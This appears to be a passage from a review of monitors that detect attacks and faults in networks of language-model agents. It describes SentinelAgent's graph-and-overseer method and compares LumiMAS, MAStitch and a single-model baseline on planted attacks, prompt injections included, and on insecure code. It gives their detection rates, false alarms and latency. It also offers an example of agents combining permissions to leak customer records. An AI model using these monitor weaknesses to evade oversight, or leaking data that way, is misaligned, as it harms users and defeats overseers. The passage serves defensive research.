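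There appears to be no public report of a graph detector protecting a network of language-model agents in production. Commercial platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and MLflow record what agents do, but according to *MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), they mainly help people inspect the records and don't detect threats by themselves.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes a graph method for more varied tasks than quiz debates. The method builds a graph of each run as it happens and checks single nodes, the links between them, and whole paths for problems. Checking paths matters because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer records and another to send emails, but emailing those records would leak them.

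SentinelAgent uses a language model as an overseer, which checks the graph against written security policies and can intervene. It therefore needs no training examples of each attack, and it need not flag behaviour that is unusual but permitted. But an ordinary mistake can comply with every security policy. If an agent multiplies two numbers wrongly, for example, the overseer would have to check the work to notice. SentinelAgent concentrates on attacks, unsafe tool use and poor coordination between agents.

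*LumiMAS* and *MAStitch* provide more measurements, although neither uses a graph neural network. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes tests on seven applications built on two common platforms. Some of the applications were designed to produce hallucinations or biased answers. Its detector is an autoencoder trained on logs of normal runs, using text features and numerical features such as those describing execution. Like GUARDIAN, it treats what it can't reconstruct well as abnormal.

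MAStitch uses language models throughout. One analyser checks each agent's activity against the role, task and tools the developer gave it. A second analyser combines these reports and looks for problems that involve several agents. MAStitch raises an alarm if a single agent's score is high enough or if the combined evidence from several agents is strong enough.

Vaknin and colleagues compared the two on small applications such as a trip planner, an estate agency assistant and a program that writes games. Five of their tests used planted attacks. In the sixth, nobody interfered, and a run counted as abnormal if the code scanner Bandit found a vulnerability of medium or high severity in the game the agents wrote. The next table compares the average result for the five planted attacks with the result for insecure code. The third method in the table is a single language model that reads the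 log with a prompt written for this task.

| Method | Planted attacks: accuracy / recall / false positive rate | Insecure code: accuracy / recall / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | 75% / 80% / 30% | 56% / 68% / 36% |
| MAStitch | 93% / 88% / 3% | 78% / 87% / 31% |
| Single language model | 75% / 62% / 11% | 63% / 29% / 3% |

All three were less accurate on errors that nobody planted. MAStitch still found most of the insecure programs, but its false positive rate was about ten times as high as for planted attacks. The single language model made few false alarms but missed 71% of the insecure programs. LumiMAS was only slightly better than guessing, since half of the 200 logs in each test were abnormal.

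Part of the difference may come from the application, because only the insecure-code test used the game-writing program. MAStitch's thresholds also came from logs of the trip planner with and without prompt injections, so they may have suited attacks better than faulty code. A developer worried about insecure code could run Bandit on the code instead. A detector would be more valuable for mistakes that no scanner can recognise, such as a wrong figure in a report, but those are harder to label for a test.

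MAStitch took nearly 13 seconds and used about 60,000 tokens per log on average, while LumiMAS took about a tenth of a second. MAStitch's speed may be acceptable for checking a finished report, but it is slow for a defence that has to stop a message before another agent acts on it.

This comparison included no graph detectors. Vaknin and colleagues suggest that the structural assumptions behind G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SentinelAgent may limit them in changing environments, but didn't test this. Such a test would be fairly easy to set up, because the logs already record which agent did what and in which order.
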